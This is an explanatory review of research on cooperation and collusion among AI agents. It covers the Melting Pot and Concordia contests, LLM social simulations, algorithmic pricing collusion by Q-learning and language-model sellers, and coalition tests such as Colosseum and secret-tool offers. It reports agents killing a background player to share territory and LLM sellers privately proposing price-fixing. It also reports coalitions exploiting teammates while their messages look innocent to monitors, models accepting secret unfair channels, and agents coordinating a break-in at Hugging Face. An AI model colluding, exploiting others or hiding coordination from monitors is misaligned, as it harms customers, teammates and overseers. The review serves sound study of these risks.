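*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest held in 2023. Entrants prepared agents for four substrates, including Cleanup and a territory game. They could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the final ranking used 51 others. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the organisers' best baseline.

The winning entry used hand-written rules and did no learning. Its designers wrote separate rules for each substrate, including a way to distinguish their own agents from the background agents, and refined them by watching the agents play. Many high-scoring teams left the background agents with low rewards, and these rewards were lowest with hand-written policies. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. The two coordinated well with each other, but a test of cooperation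 should not have rewarded them for killing the other agent.

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking encouraged this. They had not expected entrants to exploit the difference between the two populations. The top two teams also ranked highly because of their scores in a few substrates. They did very badly in others, but averaging over all four substrates hid this. The organisers suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones too closely. Eight teams improved on the baselines, but the ranking does not show which of them had built the most cooperative agents.

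### The Concordia contest

The successor contest, held in 2024, applied the same idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In Concordia, agents describe their intended actions in words, and a program called the game master determines what happens. The five situations were choosing a pub with friends, haggling over fruit, organising a strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and a reality show built from games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

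All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and supplied only the surrounding code, such as instructions, memory and calculations. This prevented rich teams from buying a better result. The teams again developed their agents on public scenarios and faced new ones in the final, some of which included uncooperative partners.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible result to the highest. Only five entries did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, following conventions, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion,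 while the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

The final had only 14 scenarios. Several entrants said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to those. The model also sometimes strayed from its goal or produced irrelevant text. The contest is therefore better evidence of how far clever instructions can improve a weak model than of what language models can do in late 2026.

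### Simulated societies and human players

Researchers also experiment with groups of language models to learn how cooperation arises or how people might behave. In GovSim, an early example that Piatti, Jin and colleagues published in 2024, simulated agents share a resource that grows back, and each decides how much to take in every period. Groups tended to overuse the resource, much like the independent learners in Commons Harvest. Because each group is made up of copies of the same model, this is a self-play result. It does not show whether the agents would respond to different partners or behave at all like people.

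Comparing models with people requires human data from the same game. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which people had played a prisoner's dilemma on two networks of 625 and 604 players. In each round, players chose one action for all their neighbours. Against each neighbour, a player earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, because a player whose neighbour defects loses nothing by cooperating. The prompts called the actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

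The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on a regular grid, where each player had about four neighbours. Cooperation rates differed widely between models, and Llama 4's came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. With Llama 4, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. Part of this agreement comes from selection, since they chose the model for its resemblance to the human data.

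The simulated players resembled people less closely as individuals. On the grid, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points between individuals. The simulated players averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. On a network where some players had many more neighbours than others, the standard deviations were closer, at 14.8 points for the simulated players and 15.8 for people.

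The models also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People's willingness to cooperate changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. The models often reacted more sharply, and on the grid their response after a defection was in the opposite direction to people's. Replacing 20% of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of the distributions closer to the human ones, but did not correct how the models responded to neighbours. A simulation can therefore match a human average for the wrong reasons, and would then be a poor guide to what people would do if the payoffs changed.

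### Contributing whatever the risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) changed the incentives directly. In their game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose everything with probability p.

If every player pays an equal 20-unit share of the target, each keeps 20 units. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does better by paying when p is above one half and by keeping its money when p is below one half. When p = 0, there is no risk of loss, so any contribution is wasted.

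The researchers tested five models in groups of identical copies. Four of the five contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. The table shows the average contribution per player under different prompts. The neutral prompt omitted phrases such as "climate account" and "disaster", and the prompts in the last three columns added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered.

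| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
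| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the models seem to have been following a default of paying a fair share. A very cautious player might reasonably pay 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but caution cannot explain paying when there is no risk. Generosity cannot explain it either, because the money helps nobody. When the goal was stated, every model with this default except Grok followed it less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Three models mostly gave the right answer when asked separately which strategy earned more, yet contributed the same amount as before.

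The models adapted to their partners to some extent. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players that always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group. With the three fixed-amount types, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for four of the models. Risk explained at most 5%, though it would explain half for a player that always chose the best reply. Claude and Gemini mostly stopped paying once they could no longer affect the outcome, whereas Qwen and Grok kept paying. The models played 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all 186 the best reply happened to be the fair share.

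Tests with mixed groups revealed a weakness that had not appeared in self-play. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, because nearly every agent contributed exactly 2 units in each round. Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round, and when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents' habit left no surplus to make up for a partner that did not share it, which is much the same problem as in the two-button example.

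### What social simulation can study

These results raise the question of whether language models are suitable subjects for studying cooperation. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that models trained only to predict text are not, because cooperation is a problem only for agents that could do better for themselves by acting against the group. In their view, such a model has nothing to gain or lose in the situation it describes, so it can imitate cooperation without facing the problem that cooperation solves. It may therefore be suitable for studying how opinions, conventions and fashions spread, but not for studying bargaining, punishment or the formation of norms.

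Downes and colleagues ran a pilot with 540 agents from three model families. Groups of four drew supplies from a common store. In one condition, an agent that used up its own reserve was permanently out of the game. To survive all eight periods, it had to take at least 13.75 units per period on average, and it could take up to 36. Between 22% and 32% of the agents in this condition went bankrupt, depending on the model. No agent in any condition always took the maximum.

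The pilot cannot test the theory because, as its designers admit, the simulation contained no social dilemma. The program always granted requests in full, and the store could never collapse, so taking more harmed nobody. The bankruptcies seem to have occurred because the agents followed the story of a scarce common resource instead of their actual payoffs, like the models that paid to prevent a disaster that could not happen. Simple arithmetic errors could also explain the bankruptcies.

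The argument is a persuasive warning against using models as substitutes for people, and the network experiment supports it, but it is less persuasive as a claim about models in general. In *CoopEval*, models told to maximise their own points nearly always defected unless a mechanism let them earn more by cooperating, so they can respond to incentives in a prompt. Reinforcement learning on the payoffs of a game also goes beyond predicting text, and Downes and colleagues themselves propose such training as the next test. The agents' behaviour also matters to anyone who plans to deploy them, whether or not the agents have interests of their own.

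### Threats to validity

Language models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may repeat a textbook answer. Neutral labels such as "green" and "brown" make this less likely, but a model can still recognise the payoffs. A stronger test changes the game so that the familiar answer is wrong, as Huynh and colleagues did by setting the risk to zero.

**Prompt wording.** When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, while Claude's and Gemini's hardly changed. Hayler and colleagues found that renaming the light's two settings, or translating Cat & Dog into German, changed some models' choices even though the payoffs stayed the same. Some programs that models wrote for the game relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze*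 (cat) in German.

Results from too few training runs can be misleading. In the two-button game, two runs have an even chance of settling on the same colour, in which case cross-play would look perfect. With eight runs, the chance that all agree is 1 in 128. Wolski and colleagues found that real cross-play scores also tend to fall into separate clusters, so a few runs can miss some of them. Running more episodes with the same trained agents does not solve this problem. The first Melting Pot experiments trained each kind of agent only once per substrate, and the 2022 version trained each kind three times. Testing language models on too few games is also a problem. A group that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding in ten games out of ten.

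**Rewarding unconditional kindness.** Many tests count how often agents cooperate or how often a group reaches its goal. In the main self-play experiment, all-Gemini and all-Grok groups both reached the target in every game, but each Gemini player kept an expected 20 units and each Grok player only 5. The choice of partners matters as much as the choice of measure. The table shows average payoffs per round over 100 rounds of the usual prisoner's dilemma.

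| Policy tested | With its own copy | With a partner that always defects | With a partner that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Testing a policy only with copies of itself gives tit-for-tat the same score as a policy that any partner can exploit. Adding partners that always defect separates the two. But if most of the partners always cooperate and the score counts only the tested agent's payoff, constant defection scores highest. The score must also count the partners' payoffs, because a partner that always cooperates gets nothing when paired with a constant defector.

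### A checklist for a sound test

1. Train each kind of agent several times from scratch, and report self-play and cross-play separately.
2. Use held-out partners that the designers have not seen, including some that reciprocate, some that always cooperate and some that always defect.
3. Vary how many places the tested agents fill, from a single visitor to the whole group.
4. Change the stakes, and include cases in which cooperating helps nobody.
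5. Force one agent to break the pattern and record how the others respond, as researchers do with pricing agents.
6. With language models, repeat the test with neutral labels, reworded prompts and altered payoffs.
7. Report what the tested agents, their partners and anyone else affected each gained or lost, and compare the tested agents' results with the best available reply.

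## Collusion between pricing and trading agents

Two sellers that keep their prices high by matching each other would pass many tests of cooperation. They reciprocate, they raise their prices again after a price war, and both earn more than they would by competing, at their customers' expense.

### Definitions of collusion

Neither joint gain nor total welfare is enough to tell exploitation from cooperation. Suppose three agents earn 3 each, then two of them change their policies and earn 5 each while the third earns nothing. The pair's joint reward has risen from 6 to 10 and the total from 9 to 10, but the pair has exploited the third agent. If the pair then gave the third agent 3, the rewards would be 3.5, 3.5 and 3. The total would still be 10 and the pair would still have gained, but no agent would be worse off than at the start.

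*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues) defines collusion by who gains and who loses. A change of policies is weakly collusive if at least two colluders each earn more and every victim earns less. It is strongly collusive if the policies before and after the change are also both Nash equilibria. The definition doesn't require secrecy or intent, because the victims lose just as much without them.

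This definition can cover too much. If two firms independently improve their products and a third loses its customers, the change is weakly collusive even though neither firm considered the other. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires communication, which can include observing each other's past actions. It also lets an outside party, such as a platform operator, decide which actions are harmful, instead of relying on the agents' own gains and losses. One of its examples is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack during a test and harmed Hugging Face, but it is not obvious that the agents gained anything.

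Other definitions require secrecy. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), collusion has no universal definition but generally refers to secretive cooperation at the expense of others. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) adds that the agents must depart from the rules the system's designer intended. Economists care more about what holds an arrangement together. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) explains that, for economists, high prices count as collusion only if sellers also reward one another for keeping prices up and punish one another for cutting them.

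| Definition | Is the move from 3, 3, 3 to 5, 5, 0 collusion? |
|---|---|
| Foxabbott and colleagues, weak | Yes |
| Foxabbott and colleagues, strong | Only if no agent could have gained by changing its policy alone, either before or after |
| Rose and colleagues | Only if the pair exchanged messages or observed each other's moves, and an outside party considers their actions harmful |
| *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* | Only if the pair acted in secret and against the designer's rules |
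| Economists' usage | Only if each member of the pair would lose later by abandoning the arrangement |

The third agent loses 3 in every row. The weak definition is therefore the most useful for deciding whether anyone was harmed, while the extra conditions help explain how an arrangement arose and whether it will last. Even the weak definition depends on the starting point, since an agent that was already earning nothing could not become a victim. For prices, the usual starting point is the price sellers would charge if they competed.

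Collusion is explicit if the agents agree on it through messages, and tacit if it emerges from how they react to each other's behaviour. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements, so sellers that learned to collude without messages could escape it.

### Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues tested whether this could happen. In their simulated market, two sellers set their prices at the same time in every period, and each unit costs them 1 to make. A customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. The share of customers who choose seller 1 is

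q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. A seller that undercuts its rival gains customers, but not all of them. In a single period the only equilibrium is for both to charge about 1.47, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest if both charge about 1.93, the monopoly price. With only these two prices, as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) point out in *Artificial Collusion*, the sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows one seller's profit per period.

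| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.93** | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

The standard measure of the buyers' benefit in this model is ¼ ln D, where D is the denominator of the formula above. If both sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, the buyers' benefit falls from 0.715 to 0.327, while the sellers' joint profit rises from 0.446 to 0.675. The buyers lose more than the sellers gain, so total welfare falls, unlike in the three-agent example, where it rose.

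The sellers were ordinary Q-learning agents. Each could choose from 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The only history available to them was the two prices from the previous period. Their discount factor was 0.95. They could not send messages, and nobody had instructed them to collude. At first they chose prices at random, then relied more and more on what they had learned. Training ended when neither seller's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods.

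To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used an index called the profit gain:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller after training, πᴺ is the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is the profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. If the sellers earn 0.32 each, for example,

Δ = (0.32 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.0971 / 0.1146 ≈ 0.85

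Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, and the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. With the settings they studied most closely, the average gain was 85% for two sellers, 64% for three and 56% for four.

A high profit gain doesn't show why prices are high. Two sellers that always charged the monopoly price would score 1, even if neither would react to being undercut. To test for such a reaction, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would maximize its profit in that period, and then let both sellers follow their learned policies again. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods.

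When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 however large the forced cut was. The cut reduced the deviating seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both sellers charged even less in the next period before raising their prices again. This further drop fits punishment better than a drift back to the resting point.

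### Collusion or a failure to compete

High prices can also result from bad learning. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), Q-learning sellers with no memory and no concern for the future restricted their output even more than sellers that had both. These agents cannot punish a rival for past behaviour or be deterred by future losses, so they had probably just failed to learn the best policy.

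Calvano and colleagues ran the same check. The profit gain was small when their sellers had no memory. It was 16% when the discount factor was 0.35, so that the future counted for little, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding to the available prices. The sellers could evidently learn to compete when no other policy made sense.

Den Boer and colleagues were not convinced. They ran 1,000 simulations of the two-price version, which has few enough policies to examine them all:

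- In 41%, both sellers learned to charge the high price after any period in which their prices had matched, and the low price otherwise. This is a collusive equilibrium, because it punishes undercutting and then forgives it.
- In 2.4%, both charged the high price only as long as neither had ever undercut.
- In 3.6%, both always charged the low price.
- In the remaining 53%, the policies were not an equilibrium at all.

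Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. Much of the high pricing therefore came from sellers that had not reached a collusive equilibrium.

They also showed that the forced price cut can be misleading. Suppose seller 1 charges the low price only after it alone has undercut, and seller 2 charges the low price only after seller 1 alone has undercut. If an experimenter forces seller 1 to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Over the two periods, seller 1 earns 0.3679 + 0.2229 = 0.59 instead of 0.675, just as if seller 2 had punished it. But seller 1 never reacts when seller 2 undercuts, so seller 2 is missing an easy profit. It could earn 0.3679 in every period by always charging the low price.

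A second test that forces seller 2 to cut its price would expose this pair. One-sided pairs also can't have been common in the original experiment. The two sellers were identical before training, so in about half of such pairs the forced seller would have been the one that could undercut freely, and its cut would have been profitable. Fewer than 5% of the forced cuts were.

Calvano and colleagues also have better evidence than the price cut. For each trained seller, they calculated the best possible reply to its rival's policy. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were already playing their best reply, and the average profit gain in those sessions was 85%. At prices that high, a seller can always earn more in the current period by undercutting. If its best reply is not to undercut, undercutting must reduce its later profits. Den Boer and colleagues object that an equilibrium need not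 be collusive, but it is hard to see what else would sustain such prices. In the other sessions, some of the high pricing may well be a mistake, though one that lost sellers little profit. Across all sessions, sellers earned on average only 0.2% less than they would have with their best reply.

The objection about time is harder to answer. Training took between 400,000 and several million periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, den Boer and colleagues calculate that profit earned after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1% of a seller's total discounted profit. During those 165 periods, the sellers choose prices almost entirely at random. Random choice earns more than competition in this setup, 0.28 against 0.22 per period, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive one. If the prices were spread evenly around the competitive level, random choice would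 earn 22% less than competition.

The result also depends on the learning algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes on sellers that update their estimates for every price they could have charged, not only the one they did charge. These sellers learn faster and end up with competitive prices. Other critics found that collusion broke down when sellers moved to a different market from the one they had trained in.

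In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) proved a result similar to the folk theorem for several kinds of learning, including Q-learning, and found many ways collusion could emerge. There is also some evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software spread after 2017, and found that profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it. We would expect this if the programs were colluding, but Assad and colleagues could not inspect the programs' policies.

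Q-learning sellers can therefore learn to collude, and in this market they often do if given enough time. This does not show that they collude systematically, and it is little help in estimating how often real pricing software would collude.

### Agents that cannot sustain collusion

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, proved that a large class of learning agents always ends up competing in this kind of market. An action is empirically dominated if some other action would have earned more in almost every round so far. A domination-avoiding agent is one that learns to use such actions almost never. The theorem about prices has four assumptions:

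1. There are two sellers with equal costs and equally good products.
2. Customers divide between them according to a formula like the one above.
3. The sellers choose from a finite list of prices. Neighbouring prices are at most ε apart, and the competitive price lies within the range.
4. Both sellers avoid dominated actions.

Over time, the share of rounds in which both prices are within 2ε of the competitive price then approaches 100%. On Calvano and colleagues' price list, where neighbouring prices are about 0.04 apart, this means both prices are between about 1.40 and 1.55.

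Learning sellers can rule out high prices in steps. In a simpler market, production costs nothing, every customer buys from one of two sellers, and seller 1's share is 1 / (1 + e^(p₁ − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the sellers' prices. The competitive price is 2. If neither seller can charge more than 6, a price of 4.69 earns more than any higher price, whatever the rival charges, so both sellers learn to charge at most 4.69. Once they do, 3.70 always earns more than any higher price. The upper limit then falls to 3.00, 2.56 and 2.30, and continues towards 2. Sellers rule out prices that are too low in the same way, so the lower limit rises towards 2.

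Many standard algorithms, including fictitious play and multiplicative weights, avoid dominated actions. Multiplicative weights gradually shifts probability towards the actions that have earned the most. Agents that minimise internal regret also avoid dominated actions. In hindsight, these agents could have gained almost nothing by replacing every use of one action with another. External regret is a weaker standard that compares an agent's record only with the best single action it could have repeated throughout. Nisan and Zerah showed that agents can meet this weaker standard and still sustain arbitrarily high prices.

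The theorem does not apply to Q-learning sellers because they take future profit into account. Such a seller can learn that undercutting leads to a price war, and so keep charging a price that earns less today than a lower one would. This fits Calvano and colleagues' finding that the profit gain was small when sellers gave little weight to future profit. Memory alone would not be enough, since an agent that runs a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each situation it remembers still avoids dominated actions.

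The theorem gives no guarantee when only one seller avoids dominated actions, and it gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. A firm would also have to be willing to use such an algorithm, and a firm that expected its rival to look ahead might prefer an algorithm that could also look ahead.

Part of the proof applies to any finite game, including the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting always earns more in the current round of that game, so domination-avoiding agents end up defecting. A learning rule that stops two sellers from colluding against customers would therefore also stop two partners from helping each other. Cooperation between independent agents is desirable in autonomous navigation, network routing and resource sharing, and Nisan and Zerah ask what would allow agents to learn it there without also learning to collude where collusion does harm.

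### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without hundreds of thousands of practice periods, so the objection about time doesn't apply to them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them as sellers in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. The models arrived at prices above the competitive level, although they were not told to collude and could not message each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that a language model can follow ordinary-language instructions in many different markets, which makes it a more plausible commercial product than a Q-learning seller.

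Language models may keep prices high for a different reason than Q-learning sellers do. A Q-learning seller learns about its market entirely by trial and error, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about business, including warnings against price wars. It may keep its price high out of caution or habit, without expecting rivals to punish a price cut. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedy may differ. Rewording the instructions could change a habit, but it may not stop sellers that have found retaliation profitable.

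Sellers that share one model complicate this further. Two copies with similar instructions may choose the same high price in the first period, before either has seen what the other does, much as the identical Gemini agents all settled on the same contribution. If both copies earned more than they would by competing, this would be weak collusion against the customers, but not collusion under Rose and colleagues' definition, because the sellers would not yet have communicated. Replacing one copy with a different model would help test whether the high price depends on the shared model, and forcing one copy to cut its price would help test whether it depends on retaliation.

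Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes language models that sell several products and choose how much to supply instead of setting prices, in a market where prices fall as total supply rises. The models divided the products among themselves, which left each seller with less competition. Such specialisation is not necessarily harmful, since each firm may be supplying what it makes most cheaply. Showing harm requires comparing the resulting prices with those under competition.

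Language models can collude explicitly in auction experiments. In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Their tendency to collude varied between models and changed when they were under oversight or when an authority figure pressed them to act urgently.

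*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar market with three buyers and three sellers. Each matched pair traded at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price. If a buyer bids 90 and a seller asks 60, the price is 75. If the sellers agree to ask 80 instead, the price is 85, so the seller gains 10 and the buyer loses 10. Their combined gain from the trade stays the same, so a measure of total welfare would not show the change.

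The agents were told to maximise their own profit and could send private messages, but the prompt did not suggest any use for the messages. Sellers from all 13 models tested, which date from 2025, proposed minimum prices or took turns making the best sales. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and rated each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

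These messages are clear evidence that the models would try to fix prices without being asked. The percentages are less reliable because they come from one model's assessment of what the agents wrote and do not measure how much the buyers lost. The prompt also told the agents that a separate system handled risk checks, which may have made them less careful.

When the experimenters stopped sellers from writing to one another, some sellers made arrangements with individual buyers instead. In one game a seller repeatedly asked 40 while its buyer bid 64, so they traded at 52, and o3 rated this 9 out of 10. The victim is harder to identify here. Rival sellers may have lost a sale, but they would also lose it to a cheaper competitor, and a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are usually just bargaining. The arrangement may still have broken the rules of a sealed-bid auction. If it did, it would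 be collusion under the definition in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, even if nobody paid more because of it.

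## Telling cooperation from joint exploitation in teams of language-model agents

A private agreement between two teammates may be ordinary teamwork, or it may be the start of a coalition that gains at the expense of the other teammates or the people the team works for. This makes it harder to judge than a private agreement between sellers in a market, which looks suspicious straight away because sellers are supposed to compete.

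In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) print two private messages that show how similar cooperation and joint exploitation can look. In one, an agent says it will take an urgent job that suits it and suggests that its partner take a different one so that they don't duplicate work. In the other, an agent suggests that it and its partner nudge their teammates towards the heavy work and keep the light jobs for themselves. The researchers had told only the second pair to maximise its own joint reward, but in both messages the agent shares information, divides work and asks for a commitment.

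Members of a harmful coalition, like members of a good team, have to know each other's plans, stay out of each other's way and keep their word. Making agents better at cooperating may therefore make them better at colluding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* expects that it will be difficult to balance cooperation against the risk of collusion, and warns that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe by itself.

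### Regret against the best team result

Nakamura and colleagues built their framework, Colosseum, around tasks with a known team reward. In one task, agents talk for several rounds and then each claims at most one software ticket. The team gains reward for completing tickets, especially urgent ones, and loses reward for effort and duplicate claims. Other tasks involve scheduling meetings or moving patients and supplies between hospitals.

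Since each agent acts only once and the rules give a reward for every combination of actions, the researchers can compare what the team did with the best it could have done:

overall regret = best possible total − actual total

They also measure who bore the loss. For each agent, they calculate how much more it could have earned by changing its own action while the others kept theirs. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average for this figure minus the coalition's average.

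Suppose four agents could earn 6 each, and 24 is the best possible total. Two of them privately agree to take tickets worth 7 each and talk the other two into tickets worth 3 each, although two tickets worth 4 are still free. The total is 20, so

overall regret = 24 − 20 = 4

coalition advantage = (4 − 3) − (7 − 7) = 1

If the worst possible total were 4, the regret on a scale from 0 to 1 would be 4/20, or 0.2.

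Each outsider has lost 3 compared with the best plan, but the coalition advantage is only 1 because it takes the colluders' choices as given. If the colluders had left no better ticket free, the coalition advantage would have been zero. Overall regret has the opposite weakness, since it would also be 4 if four honest agents had misunderstood one another.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of a team a private channel, without telling them to misuse it, and compared the team with one that had only a public channel. In another condition, they also told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. GPT-5.4 read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

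| Change from a public channel only | Private channel | Private channel and instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Conversation score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude unprompted, but a rise in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence. If the private channel made no difference, each model would have about an even chance of showing some rise, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. Fifteen or more would do so only about 1% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. A pair that talks more may simply coordinate better.

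The experiment is more informative about the gap between words and actions. Models whose conversations looked more collusive did not gain a larger advantage, and the correlation was slightly negative both with the instruction (−0.14) and without it (−0.24). Some agents planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage even though their messages looked innocent. In a separate test, a pair gained less advantage when urged to deceive and manipulate than when asked to maximise its joint reward. A monitor that reads only messages will therefore flag some agents whose plans to collude have no effect, and will miss some coalitions that do gain an advantage.

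A good team result can also be misleading. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without lowering the team's total. When a coalition included the agent in charge of supplies, overall regret stayed as low as in an honest team, between 0.04 and 0.09, and the coalition usually came out ahead of the other agents. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer useful actions and did less well, so agents that control shared resources need closer checks.

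### Choosing an unfair advantage

Colosseum gave its agents a private channel they had not asked for. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would accept such a channel when they were free to refuse. Groups of four agents played one of two games. In Liar's Bar, a player lays cards face down and claims that they match a target card, and the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses a challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. The other game was a text version of Cleanup, where apples stop growing unless someone cleans the river.

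One agent was offered either a private channel or secret strategy hints to share with a partner of its choice. In the standard offer, the agent was told that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The tool became active only if the partner also agreed, and either agent could refuse without penalty.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. The table shows the percentage of the time that six of the models accepted the private channel under different wordings.

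| Wording of the offer | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: secret and unfair | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral: private and exclusive | 58 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No mention of the game's designer | 0 | 0 | 52 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| No statement that it is unfair | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
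| Raises ethical concerns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 81 |
| Ethical concerns and possible penalties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 |

Both models that refused the standard offer accepted the same channel when it was offered in neutral wording. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of how a model will act when nobody points out that an advantage is unfair. Someone trying to corrupt a team has no reason to point this out.

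Zeng and Rudzicz also checked whether the models accepted because they took an offer from the game's designer as permission. Most of the models that had accepted continued to do so when the offer did not mention the designer. Another control removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, in case the instruction to win was responsible. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel, and the eight open-weight models did not change.

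A third control offered tools that every player could use on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted these, so it distinguished fair from unfair help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused them as well, so its earlier refusals may have reflected a general reluctance to take extra tools. Under neutral wording, however, both models accepted the secret tools more often than harmless ones, so they were not simply agreeing to everything.

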